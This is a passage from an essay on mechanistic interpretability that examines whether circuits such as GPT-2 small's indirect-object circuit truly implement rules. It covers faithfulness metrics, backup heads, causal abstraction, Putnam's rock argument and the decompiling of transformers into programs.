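The indirect-object circuit accounts for only part of what GPT-2 small does with the sentences it is meant to explain, though anyone might propose its rule, which can be stated in words like "name" and "repeated". The Fourier circuit, by contrast, gets every sum right using a rule that hardly anyone would have written down beforehand.

### The rule and the heads that carry it out

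In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, with random first names, places and objects, and put the two names in either order. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

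They attributed this to a rule with three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

| Class of heads | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
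| Induction | 4 | Use that information to signal the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the text, read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the text, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly matter once researchers remove the name movers |

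The evidence for the third step is good. Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of names through each name mover's copying matrix, and more than 95 percent of the time the input name was among the top five output tokens. For an average head, the figure was below 20 percent. The negative name movers do the opposite just as reliably, although the rule has no step that works against the answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions so that it is less confident when it is wrong.

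The other two steps match the heads more loosely. No class of heads has the job of finding names. The duplicate-token heads detect repeats, and two of the three do so even in sequences of random tokens. The second step discards a place in the text more than it discards a name. To show this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences, in which the names were different, or the two names in the opening clause had swapped places, or both. The results roughly fit the formula

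$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T.$$

In this formula, $P$ is 1 if the heads point to the position of the first "John" and −1 if they point to Mary's position. $T$ is 1 if they carry the name "John", 0 if they carry an unrelated name, and −1 if they carry "Mary". When the heads point to Mary's position but carry the name "John", the formula gives −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), so the model ranks "John" above "Mary". The heads therefore mainly pass on a position to avoid. In the original sentences, avoiding that position has the same effect as avoiding the repeated name, so the rule predicts the answer without quite describing how the model reaches it.

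### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. $F(M)$ is the model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ is the average when only the circuit's heads work normally. To compute $F(C)$, they replaced the output of every other head with that head's average output over sentences from the same template that contained three different names.

Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's score, $F(C)$, is to the full model's, $F(M)$. The model scored 3.56, and the circuit scored 0.46 less, or 87 percent of the model's score.

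Completeness is a stricter requirement. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, which means that the circuit and the model should respond alike when both lose the same heads. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms for a task, and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that mechanism from both, the circuit fails and the model carries on.

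Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, there should be some set of other heads such that removing the head has a noticeable effect once that set is gone.

The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads barely did. Removing either of the two least important backup heads changed the logit difference by 0.04, from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers had removed other heads. The circuit did well on completeness when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole difference between a model that can do the task and one that has no preference between the names. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

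"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports a smaller circuit, without backup or negative heads, that was about as faithful as the full one. Faithfulness alone therefore couldn't have shown that the ten omitted heads belonged in the circuit.

All these figures also depend on the model's MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running. Removing the first MLP made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any one of the others did little harm, but removing all of them brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The 87 percent is thus the score of 26 heads plus every MLP in the model, not the share of the computation that the circuit explains.

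### What the score depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the same circuit can get very different scores depending on how it is tested. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the model's did. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average outputs, and it was higher for one order of the names than the other.

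The circuit's score also depends on when the averaging is done. Suppose the right name leads by 4 in the model and 3 in the circuit on one sentence, and by 0.1 in the model and 0.5 in the circuit on another. Averaging the leads first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a score of 1.75/2.05, or 85 percent. Calculating a score for each sentence first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent.

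Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model is almost undecided. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the worst cases among sentences of the original kind and found that the circuit's output could be very different from the model's. Some of these failures occurred when the context was romantic, while others followed no obvious pattern.

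Some choices between methods are choices about what the circuit should explain. If researchers replace a head's output with its average over similar sentences, the replacement keeps the information those sentences share, including that a name should come next. Replacing the output with zeros removes that information too. Wang and colleagues used averages, so their circuit explains which name the model produces when it is going to produce one, but not why it predicts a name in that position.

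The indirect-object circuit can be a rule for choosing between two names without explaining why a name comes next, just as the rule for adding "-ed" doesn't explain why a speaker is talking about the past. But this gap means that a faithfulness score has no meaning until someone specifies the ablation, and that a figure like 87 percent isn't enough to determine whether the model follows the rule.

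### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers, expecting the model to fail, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads now accounted for most of the increase in the logit for "Mary", and one of the negative heads had begun to raise it too.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. On the sentences they tested, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their normal outputs, which kept those heads from responding to the loss, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads' response therefore does sustain the behavior. The response also grew as the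 researchers removed more name movers.

The circuit is hard to call a tacit rule in Davies's sense, because he required a single common cause behind all of a rule's instances. The name movers seem to be that cause for the third step, since every answer passes through them, but the model performs almost as well without them. Either the model has two mechanisms for one rule, or the mechanism includes more than the name movers.

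The choice depends on whether the backup heads switch on when the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that they don't. On their account, certain heads always push against the signal from the name movers, in proportion to its strength, and removing the signal merely releases them. If $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is intact and 0 when nothing is left of it, such a head contributes

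$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\gamma$ is negative. With $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.7$, for instance, the head contributes 0.3 in the intact model and 1 after the removal. An observer who compared only these two cases would think a backup had woken up, but the same straight line covers both.

Distinguishing a linear response from a switch-like one requires testing intermediate values. Ahmad and colleagues did this mainly in four larger models that judged whether statements were true. They fitted lines to the effects at three signal strengths, and the lines predicted the effects at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed such a line, all pushing against the signal, which leaves three heads unexplained. Gong and colleagues' figures are compatible with the account, since the backup heads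 already contributed something in the intact model and responded gradually, although Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a single group of name movers, negative heads and backups performs the third step, with no separate mechanism in reserve. On this view, the heads are always active together, and removing some changes the balance among the rest. There would still be one mechanism per rule, but its heads don't all do what the rule describes. Only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. Two attend to both names about equally and copy both, and another attends more to "John". "Output the name that is left" describes the sum of the heads' contributions, not what each head does. Smolensky described Ohm's law in his network the same way.

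Nobody has established why models develop this arrangement. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the task strengthened the compensation for one of the name movers. It suggests dropout as part of the explanation but does not test this.

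### Sentences outside the template

Adding "Mary was happy" to the example, just before John gives the drink, makes both names occur twice, so the rule has nothing to output. When Wang and colleagues used sentences like this to try to make the model fail, it chose the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, errors stayed below 1 percent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause them. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repeats. But it still chose the right name about three times out of four, which the rule cannot explain.

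In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit by itself on such sentences. The table gives the average logit differences. The researchers built the extended circuit afterwards.

| Sentences | Whole model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
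| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model on sentences that its rule can't handle. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, only the second "John" feeds into the heads that detect repeats. When researchers run the circuit alone, they overwrite what arrives from every other word, including the second "Mary". The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" has been repeated, so it always avoids "John", the wrong answer.

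They then looked for the circuit that the model really uses. All 26 heads mattered again, and a search through the rest of the model found no important new ones. The original circuit had 110 connections but lacked ten from each repeat of "Mary". Through these added connections, the heads that normally inhibit "John" receive evidence against both names. The order of the names then affects the outcome, apparently because one of the previous-token heads mostly attends to whichever name came first. The extended circuits reproduced a little under four fifths of the model's logit difference, so they are less faithful than the original circuit was on the sentences it was found on.

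Griffiths and colleagues say that the circuit "breaks when presented with small syntactic variations", but they cite no study for this. Their claim seems to contradict Nainani and colleagues, who concluded that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Much of the disagreement disappears when the heads are considered separately from the connections between them. The same heads work on the altered sentences, but the original wiring, run alone, no longer matches the model. When "Mary" appears three times, the logit difference from the original wiring is more than two and a half times the model's. Griffiths and colleagues also describe the components of such circuits as highly modular, which is consistent with the model reusing the heads.

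Part of the conflict remains, because Nainani and colleagues only inserted extra sentences and left the original wording alone. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the task in other ways, for example by using passive sentences or three people instead of two. They used an automatic method to find a separate circuit for each version, then tested each circuit on the other version in its pair. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs had circuits that worked about equally well in both directions. Six worked in one direction only, and one in neither. Across two larger models, three of 14 pairs worked in both directions.

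These results only weakly support Griffiths and colleagues. Rai, Geva and Yao counted any drop in faithfulness larger than the noise as a failure, so a failed transfer may reflect only a small drop, and a one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other. They also compared automatically discovered circuits and did not test Wang and colleagues' heads. It is still unknown whether those 26 heads also handle "a drink was given by John to".

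They also warn more generally that a single faithful circuit may combine separate mechanisms. They mixed examples of two unrelated tasks, such as addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit. The method found one that was about as faithful to both tasks as separate circuits were, although it was largely a union of two mechanisms. A faithful circuit for sentences about John and Mary could likewise combine several mechanisms that handle different sentences.

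The heads also do things unrelated to indirect objects. When Wang and colleagues gave the model random tokens followed by the same tokens again, most of the name movers and backups raised the logit of the right next token, and the negative heads lowered it. Griffiths and colleagues add that circuits of this kind recur in other tasks and languages. The heads seem to perform operations like "detect a repeated token" and "copy the attended token", and the rule about names describes the result of applying these operations to a certain kind of sentence. This makes each operation more general than the rule, which strengthens the case for calling the operations rules but weakens the case for saying that the model contains a rule specifically about indirect objects.

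### The model's mistakes

A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 small on about 99 percent of the original sentences without reproducing any of its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored the sentences that the model got right separately from those it got wrong. Under the usual kind of ablation, which substitutes average outputs, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the sentences it got right but only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. When the researchers substituted outputs from single sentences instead, the figures were 91.2 and 40.6 percent. The scores depend heavily on the ablation method, but the gap was large with both.

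Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit did worse on the model's mistakes than on its correct answers, even when they compared cases where the model was equally undecided. Without that matching, some gap would be expected, because models often make mistakes when they are almost undecided, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit is then enough to change the answer.

A search for the circuit's missing parts found 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. Adding them raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, on a fresh set of 26,000 sentences where the model made 225 mistakes. Agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind did less well, as did biasing the circuit toward the repeated name. The missing parts therefore carry information about which sentences the model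 will get wrong.

Zhang and colleagues traced some of the mistakes in detail. In one, the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara" because information from the context changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers. In another, the model answered "Vanessa" because a name mover attended less to "Katie" and a negative name mover attended more to it.

On most of these sentences, the circuit follows the rule but the model doesn't. In the traces, the missing components changed where the circuit's own heads attended, rather than outweighing a constant contribution from those heads at the output. So the circuit's contribution varies inside the working model. It looks constant in the test because the test removes whatever would change it.

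All of these figures measure a choice between two names, which makes the model look better at the task than it is. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy at 79.7 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from sentences in which the model's top prediction is neither name, and a rule for choosing between names doesn't apply to those mistakes.

### Three kinds of partial coverage

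"The circuit covers only part of the behavior" can mean that the rule doesn't apply to some sentences, that the circuit omits components that matter, or that the model's answers vary in ways the circuit doesn't explain. Solving one of these problems need not solve the others. For example, a complete circuit might still carry out a rule that applies to very few sentences.

Ordinary rules often cover only some cases. The rule for adding "-ed" applies only to verbs, and this isn't considered a defect. The indirect-object rule is limited in the same way, since it doesn't cover sentences with two repeated names. But the model handles many of these sentences with the same heads, which suggests that Wang and colleagues stated the rule too narrowly. A better rule might have the model weigh the evidence against each name instead of discarding every repeated one. That rule would be less tidy and would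 have to include the order of the names.

Some of the unexplained variation is of a kind also found in ordinary rules, such as the generalization about beer and refrigerators. The normal working of other parts of the model now explains some of GPT-2 small's mistakes, which makes the rule soft in Horgan and Tienson's sense. The variation in faithfulness from sentence to sentence is a fault in the account of how the model works, not an exception to the rule. The rule determines only which name should score higher, so a circuit still conforms to it when it favors "Mary" twice as strongly as the model does. The account has at least two of the three shortcomings Smolensky expected, since it is incomplete and imprecise.

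Omitted components are harder to compare with anything in ordinary rules. Some can be left out harmlessly, as the battery can be from a description of how a calculator adds. The first MLP may be similar if it only prepares the words for the heads that follow, although nobody has shown that this is all it does. But if an omitted component does the same job as the circuit in another way, the claim that this circuit is the model's rule is false, or at best true of a larger circuit. Gong and colleagues tested how well different circuits match the model's response when its name movers are removed. The error was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' full circuit, and 0.24 for a circuit with eight heads chosen by their own method. Wang and colleagues' most damaging sets also indicate that omitted components matter. After the same heads are removed from the circuit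 and the model, the two differ only in the components outside the circuit, so those components must account for the whole difference of up to 3.09.

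## Whether the rule is in the network or only in its description

Even if researchers identified every component that helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary", they would still have to show that these components carry out the proposed rule and don't just produce the answers it predicts. To do this, they have to match the steps of the rule to events inside the model. They choose how to match them, and with enough freedom in that choice, they could find the rule in a network that doesn't have it.

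### Agreeing with an algorithm and implementing it

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fit a model. Behavioral faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations layer by layer. Aizawa's list of sums is behaviorally but not explanatorily faithful to his adding machine.

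Causal abstraction makes the stricter requirement precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states so that interventions on one match interventions on the other. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which replaces an inner value with the value it has on a different input. Let $v$ be a variable in the algorithm $A$, and let $h$ be the part of the network $N$ that the map assigns to it. For any inputs $x$ and $x'$, the two should give the same answer after the swap:

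$$N(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')) = A(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x')).$$

On the network's side, this is activation patching. The algorithm adds an exact prediction of what the answer should become.

A network that adds three numbers, $a+b+c$, answers 6 on the input (1, 2, 3) whichever pair it adds first. To find out which pair it adds first, researchers can replace the inner value with the one the network computes on (4, 5, 7).

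| First step | Value on (4, 5, 7) | Answer to (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| $a+c$ | 11 | 2 + 11 = 13 |

Suppose a network computes $a+b+c$, and researchers want to know which two numbers it adds first. They run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the value they think holds the first sum with the corresponding value from a run on (4, 6, 9). The answer should be 13 if the network starts with $a+b$, 16 if it starts with $b+c$, and 15 if it starts with $a+c$. Some other inputs would give the same answer for two of these possibilities, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. They report the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, called interchange intervention accuracy.

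### Putnam's rock

Philosophers had already debated whether such maps make computation trivial. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system exposed to its surroundings realizes every finite automaton. For example, one automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state is never the same twice, so we can call its states over four successive minutes $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$. If A means "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B means "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just like the automaton. Any other sequence of A and B can be matched by grouping the rock's states differently.

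David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's map covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a system that implements an automaton must also follow the automaton's table in states it never entered. Chalmers conceded that this requirement is still too easy to satisfy when the automaton has no inputs and its states have no parts, since a rock with a clock and a dial would satisfy it. He therefore required the states to have parts, each corresponding to a distinct part of the physical system, and the physical parts to affect each other as the table specifies.

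Interchange interventions impose much the same requirements on a network. They put it into states that would not otherwise arise, and the strictest form of causal abstraction assigns each variable its own set of neurons. Two results from 2025 show that these requirements only partly protect causal abstraction from Putnam's objection.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list all of its possible circuits.

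A network can compute XOR in different ways. One method checks whether at least one of $a$ and $b$ is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check is true. Another checks whether $a$ is 1 without $b$ and whether $b$ is 1 without $a$, and outputs 1 if either check is true. When both inputs are 1, both methods output 0, but the two checks in the first method both come out as 1 and those in the second both come out as 0. Someone who claims to know how the network computes XOR should be able to say which method it uses.

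Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time, and on average about 536 ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map each one onto the network's units so that every interchange intervention succeeded. Both algorithms had such mappings, 159 in all. In further experiments, fewer than 2 percent of networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one labeled circuit. The median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

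The large number of explanations is less worrying than it looks, because many of them put the same algorithm in different places, and a network that holds two copies of a rule still has the rule. The labels also had to be consistent only with the units feeding into each unit, which is a weaker test than interchange intervention. It is more worrying that two different algorithms passed that stronger test. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few cases could distinguish the algorithms, and training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

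*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, an account in terms of attention heads and one in terms of neurons can both be right. The view helps less with XOR, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and at the same level. When two such explanations describe different algorithms, at least one is wrong about the network's intermediate steps, unless the network runs both algorithms in parallel.

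Someone who thinks circuits are rules must therefore show both that the proposed rule passes and that its rivals fail. The result helps the connectionist, who can say that if two algorithms fit equally well, it is the analyst who chooses between them. It is also a problem for the view that circuits are tacit rules, because Evans turned to causes when answers alone were not enough, and some tests of the causes leave the same uncertainty.

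### Finding an algorithm in an untrained model

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. If the map between them can be as complicated as one likes, there is always a map that makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the kind of interchange intervention that researchers use in practice. Apart from the network solving the task, the proof makes four assumptions:

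- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map recodes a layer's activations, and researchers do the swap in the new code before translating the result back into activations. Since every input leaves a different pattern of activations, the map can in effect identify the input (4, 5, 7), compute that $b+c$ is 12, and store this in one part of the code. A swap may produce a code that no real input gives, and the map can then translate it into any activations that make the network answer 13. The network appears to add $b$ and $c$ first even though the map has done the addition.

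Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a neural network as the map, the interchange interventions succeeded 100 percent of the time on models with random weights, which could not do the task.

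A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence of a rule in the network. It doesn't support the connectionist either, because Putnam's argument applies to computer chips as much as to rocks. A pocket calculator does add, so if a sufficiently contrived map lets us find any algorithm in it, the map is too permissive.

Much of the evidence about circuits doesn't depend on a learned map. Wang and colleagues, for example, swapped the outputs of whole attention heads between sentences, and Yang and colleagues did the same with their ABA and ABB prompts. The theorem doesn't undermine these experiments, but non-uniqueness could still affect them, since Méloux and colleagues found their competing mappings using ordinary units.

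### What limiting the maps assumes

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which amounts to rotating the axes along which researchers measure a layer's activations. With this restriction, the results for Pythia looked more sensible, because the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's accuracy during training.

The restriction to linear maps depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each variable along straight directions in the space of activations. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear map could miss a rule that is there, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information isn't stored linearly. They call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, there is no principled way to decide how complex the map can be. They suspect the linear results are closer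 to the truth but say they can't formally justify this.

A better reason for the restriction than convenience is that transformer components read the residual stream through matrices, so a later component can pick out a linear feature directly. This is close to Guarini's point that the wiring determines which parts of a vector count. Fourier circuits fit the restriction well because each frequency has its own plane, and a linear map can swap everything in that plane at once. The argument is not conclusive, because MLPs can also use information that isn't linearly encoded.

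Using even a linear map, one can find a step that the network doesn't take. Suppose a layer has two units, $u = a+b+c$ and $w = a+b-c$, and the network outputs $u$ and never uses $w$. Half the sum of the units is $a+b$ and half their difference is $c$, so rotating the axes gives one direction for each. Replacing the value along the first direction with its value from another input always produces the answer expected if the network had added $a$ and $b$ first. On (1, 2, 3), for example, taking $a+b$ from (4, 5, 7) changes $u$ from 6 to 12. Yet the network had already computed the total without using $a+b$ as a separate step. Ablation reveals the mistake, because removing $w$ changes no answers.

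Méloux and colleagues describe a similar dispute about real networks. Critics objected that such interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant, so the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer, but a rule that governs a network has to play a part in how the network ordinarily produces its answers.

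Two other checks are to apply the same method to a network with random weights, the kind of baseline that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found missing from tests of behavior, and to test the map on new content. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, the map failed. This suggests that it had memorized something about particular names, which would make it more like Marcus's table of Adam and Eve than an operation over variables. If a map works on new names, that is evidence that the rule is general and that the map isn't supplying the answers.

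### Turning a network into a program

Researchers can also write the supposed rule as a program and run it. The program doesn't use a learned map, so no such map can be computing part of the answer. But a program can give the same answers as a network while computing them differently, so it matters how the researchers obtained the program.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automatically extracted Python programs from small recurrent networks, which are not transformers. As a recurrent network goes through a list, it carries forward a hidden state, a vector of numbers that summarizes what it has read. The method looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then checks whether the hidden states form clusters or a grid that could stand for bits or whole numbers, and searches for formulas that turn each state into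 the next.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. In the network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the answer's current digit and the carry. The program was the method children learn at school, and Michaud and colleagues proved that it works for any binary numbers. This is close to what Pinker and Prince called implementational connectionism, because the network's states match the steps someone would have written down in advance.

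The networks were also perfectly accurate on the other 30 tasks, so perfect accuracy did not guarantee that this method could find a program. In some cases, the hidden states were too noisy to sort reliably into whole numbers. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous quantities. Continuous quantities don't rule out an algorithm, though a connectionist might cite these cases as evidence against one. Michaud and colleagues thought they could probably fix the second kind of failure by allowing decimal variables in the programs.

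One example is a network that adds up the last five numbers it has read. Without the simplification step, the method produced a program with five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. With simplification, it produced a program whose five variables start at zero and store the last five numbers. After reading a 7, the first program's variables are 198, −4, −3, 476 and 0, while the second program's are 7, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both programs output 7, and they agree on every later input.

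Adding constants and taking linear combinations turns one set of variables into the other, so limiting the maps to linear ones doesn't show which program is the network's own. The two programs are related much as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are, and people prefer the second program because it is simpler. The network determines how its state changes and what it outputs, but the analyst chooses the variables that describe this. A defender of rules can therefore say that the network adds the last five numbers without claiming that it has a separate variable for each of them.

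### Rules and programs for attention heads

Friedman and colleagues described most of the attention features they studied in GPT-2 small with lists of about 100 rules. They also found two less obvious kinds of rule. An absence rule suppresses a feature when a certain token has appeared. For example, one feature normally becomes active at "com" in web addresses, but an earlier "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. Absence rules affected more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, as with a feature that was more active when "games" had appeared several times.

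The rule about web addresses is soft in Horgan and Tienson's sense, because "twitter" interferes with it even though nothing in the model has broken. This exception is easy to add to the rule, unlike the ones Horgan and Tienson had in mind. It is harder to say how far these rules belong to the network. Friedman and colleagues acknowledged that the features they used may not be the best units for stating the rules. Different features would give different rules for the same head. They also treated each rule as depending on one feature per token, although attention can depend on several features of the same token.

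Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, went further by putting programs into working models. They showed a language model examples of where an attention head attends and asked it to write a Python program that predicts this from the text alone. To compare a program's attention weights with the head's, they added up the smaller of the two weights at each position and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one word and 0.2 on another, and the program puts everything on the first, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent. The best programs averaged 69 percent for GPT-2 small and 79 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

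Hayes and colleagues then replaced the attention patterns of the best-matched heads with the programs' predictions. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. In GPT-2 and Llama, this did less damage than removing the same heads. In TinyLlama, replacing heads was no better than removing them until about a quarter of the heads were affected. The researchers think that many of the heads replaced first do almost nothing, so replacing them without much damage shows little. But when they gave each head a wrong program, taken from a different category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent by the time 5 to 10 percent of the heads had been replaced.

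These programs match what the heads do better than how they do it. A head compares vectors, while a program can use ordinary software for analyzing grammar. The programs also replace only the calculation of where a head attends, and the transformer still computes what information to carry over. For 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that the language model had written for another head. This suggests that some programs describe a common pattern, but it also shows that the researchers selected programs for their fit rather than deriving them from each head's weights. A connectionist can accept all of this as small-scale behavior that rules describe.

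### Programs derived from the weights

Language models can now write a network's weights directly, without training it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks for the video game Breakout that were made this way. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then translated one of them back into code that matched the network in every game state. A network can therefore hold a program in its weights in much the same sense that Aizawa's adding machine holds one in its table. But these networks used only 4 to 6 percent of their weights, and many of those were very large. A network produced by ordinary training used nearly all of its weights, and most were small. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes a way to extract programs from trained networks, but it requires a transformer modified to make this possible.

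In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers trained in the standard way. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting positions and averaging their contents. If one step that rescales the activations is close enough to linear, researchers can translate the whole network into a RASP program without changing its behavior. But the resulting program is useless to a reader. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text was 16,201,616 lines long.

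The researchers then removed every line they could while the program still matched the network's answers on at least 90 percent of inputs, which left three lines. The program spreads its attention evenly over the text to get each character's share, then outputs the character with the largest share. For "abbab", the shares are 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for "b", so it answers "b". A network trained to copy strings without repeated tokens yielded a program with the same two steps as a previous-token head and an induction head.

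These programs are more like rules than circuit diagrams are. A diagram of the copying network would need connections from every position where the relevant token might be, and would apply only to texts of one length, whereas the program needs a single operation for all positions and lengths. This is an operation over variables in Marcus's sense, and it fits Davies's idea of a tacit rule because one mechanism produces all the instances.

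The method also failed on networks that couldn't handle longer inputs, as it should have. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, they obtained networks that still worked on the longer inputs, and they could turn these into short programs. They could not do this for networks that broke down on longer inputs. On a second set of tasks, which involved recognizing patterns in strings, the method succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that coped with longer inputs and for none of the three that didn't. If the method could read a program into any network, as Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps can, it should have also succeeded with the networks that broke down.

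Part of this contrast may come from the test itself, because a network that breaks down on long inputs can behave erratically there, and a short program would have trouble reproducing that. When the researchers tried to match the networks' behavior on only the shorter inputs, the method found programs for some of these networks but not for others. The remaining networks are the best candidates for what the connectionists described, since they behaved lawfully on the kind of inputs they were trained on, yet the method found no short program for them.

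The connectionist can also partly dispute the successful cases, because a program could pass while disagreeing with the network on one input in ten. It is unclear whether the five networks that handled longer inputs but yielded no program lacked a short program or whether the method missed it. Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to large language models. They doubted that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but thought it might contain small programs for particular tasks, as its induction heads suggest.
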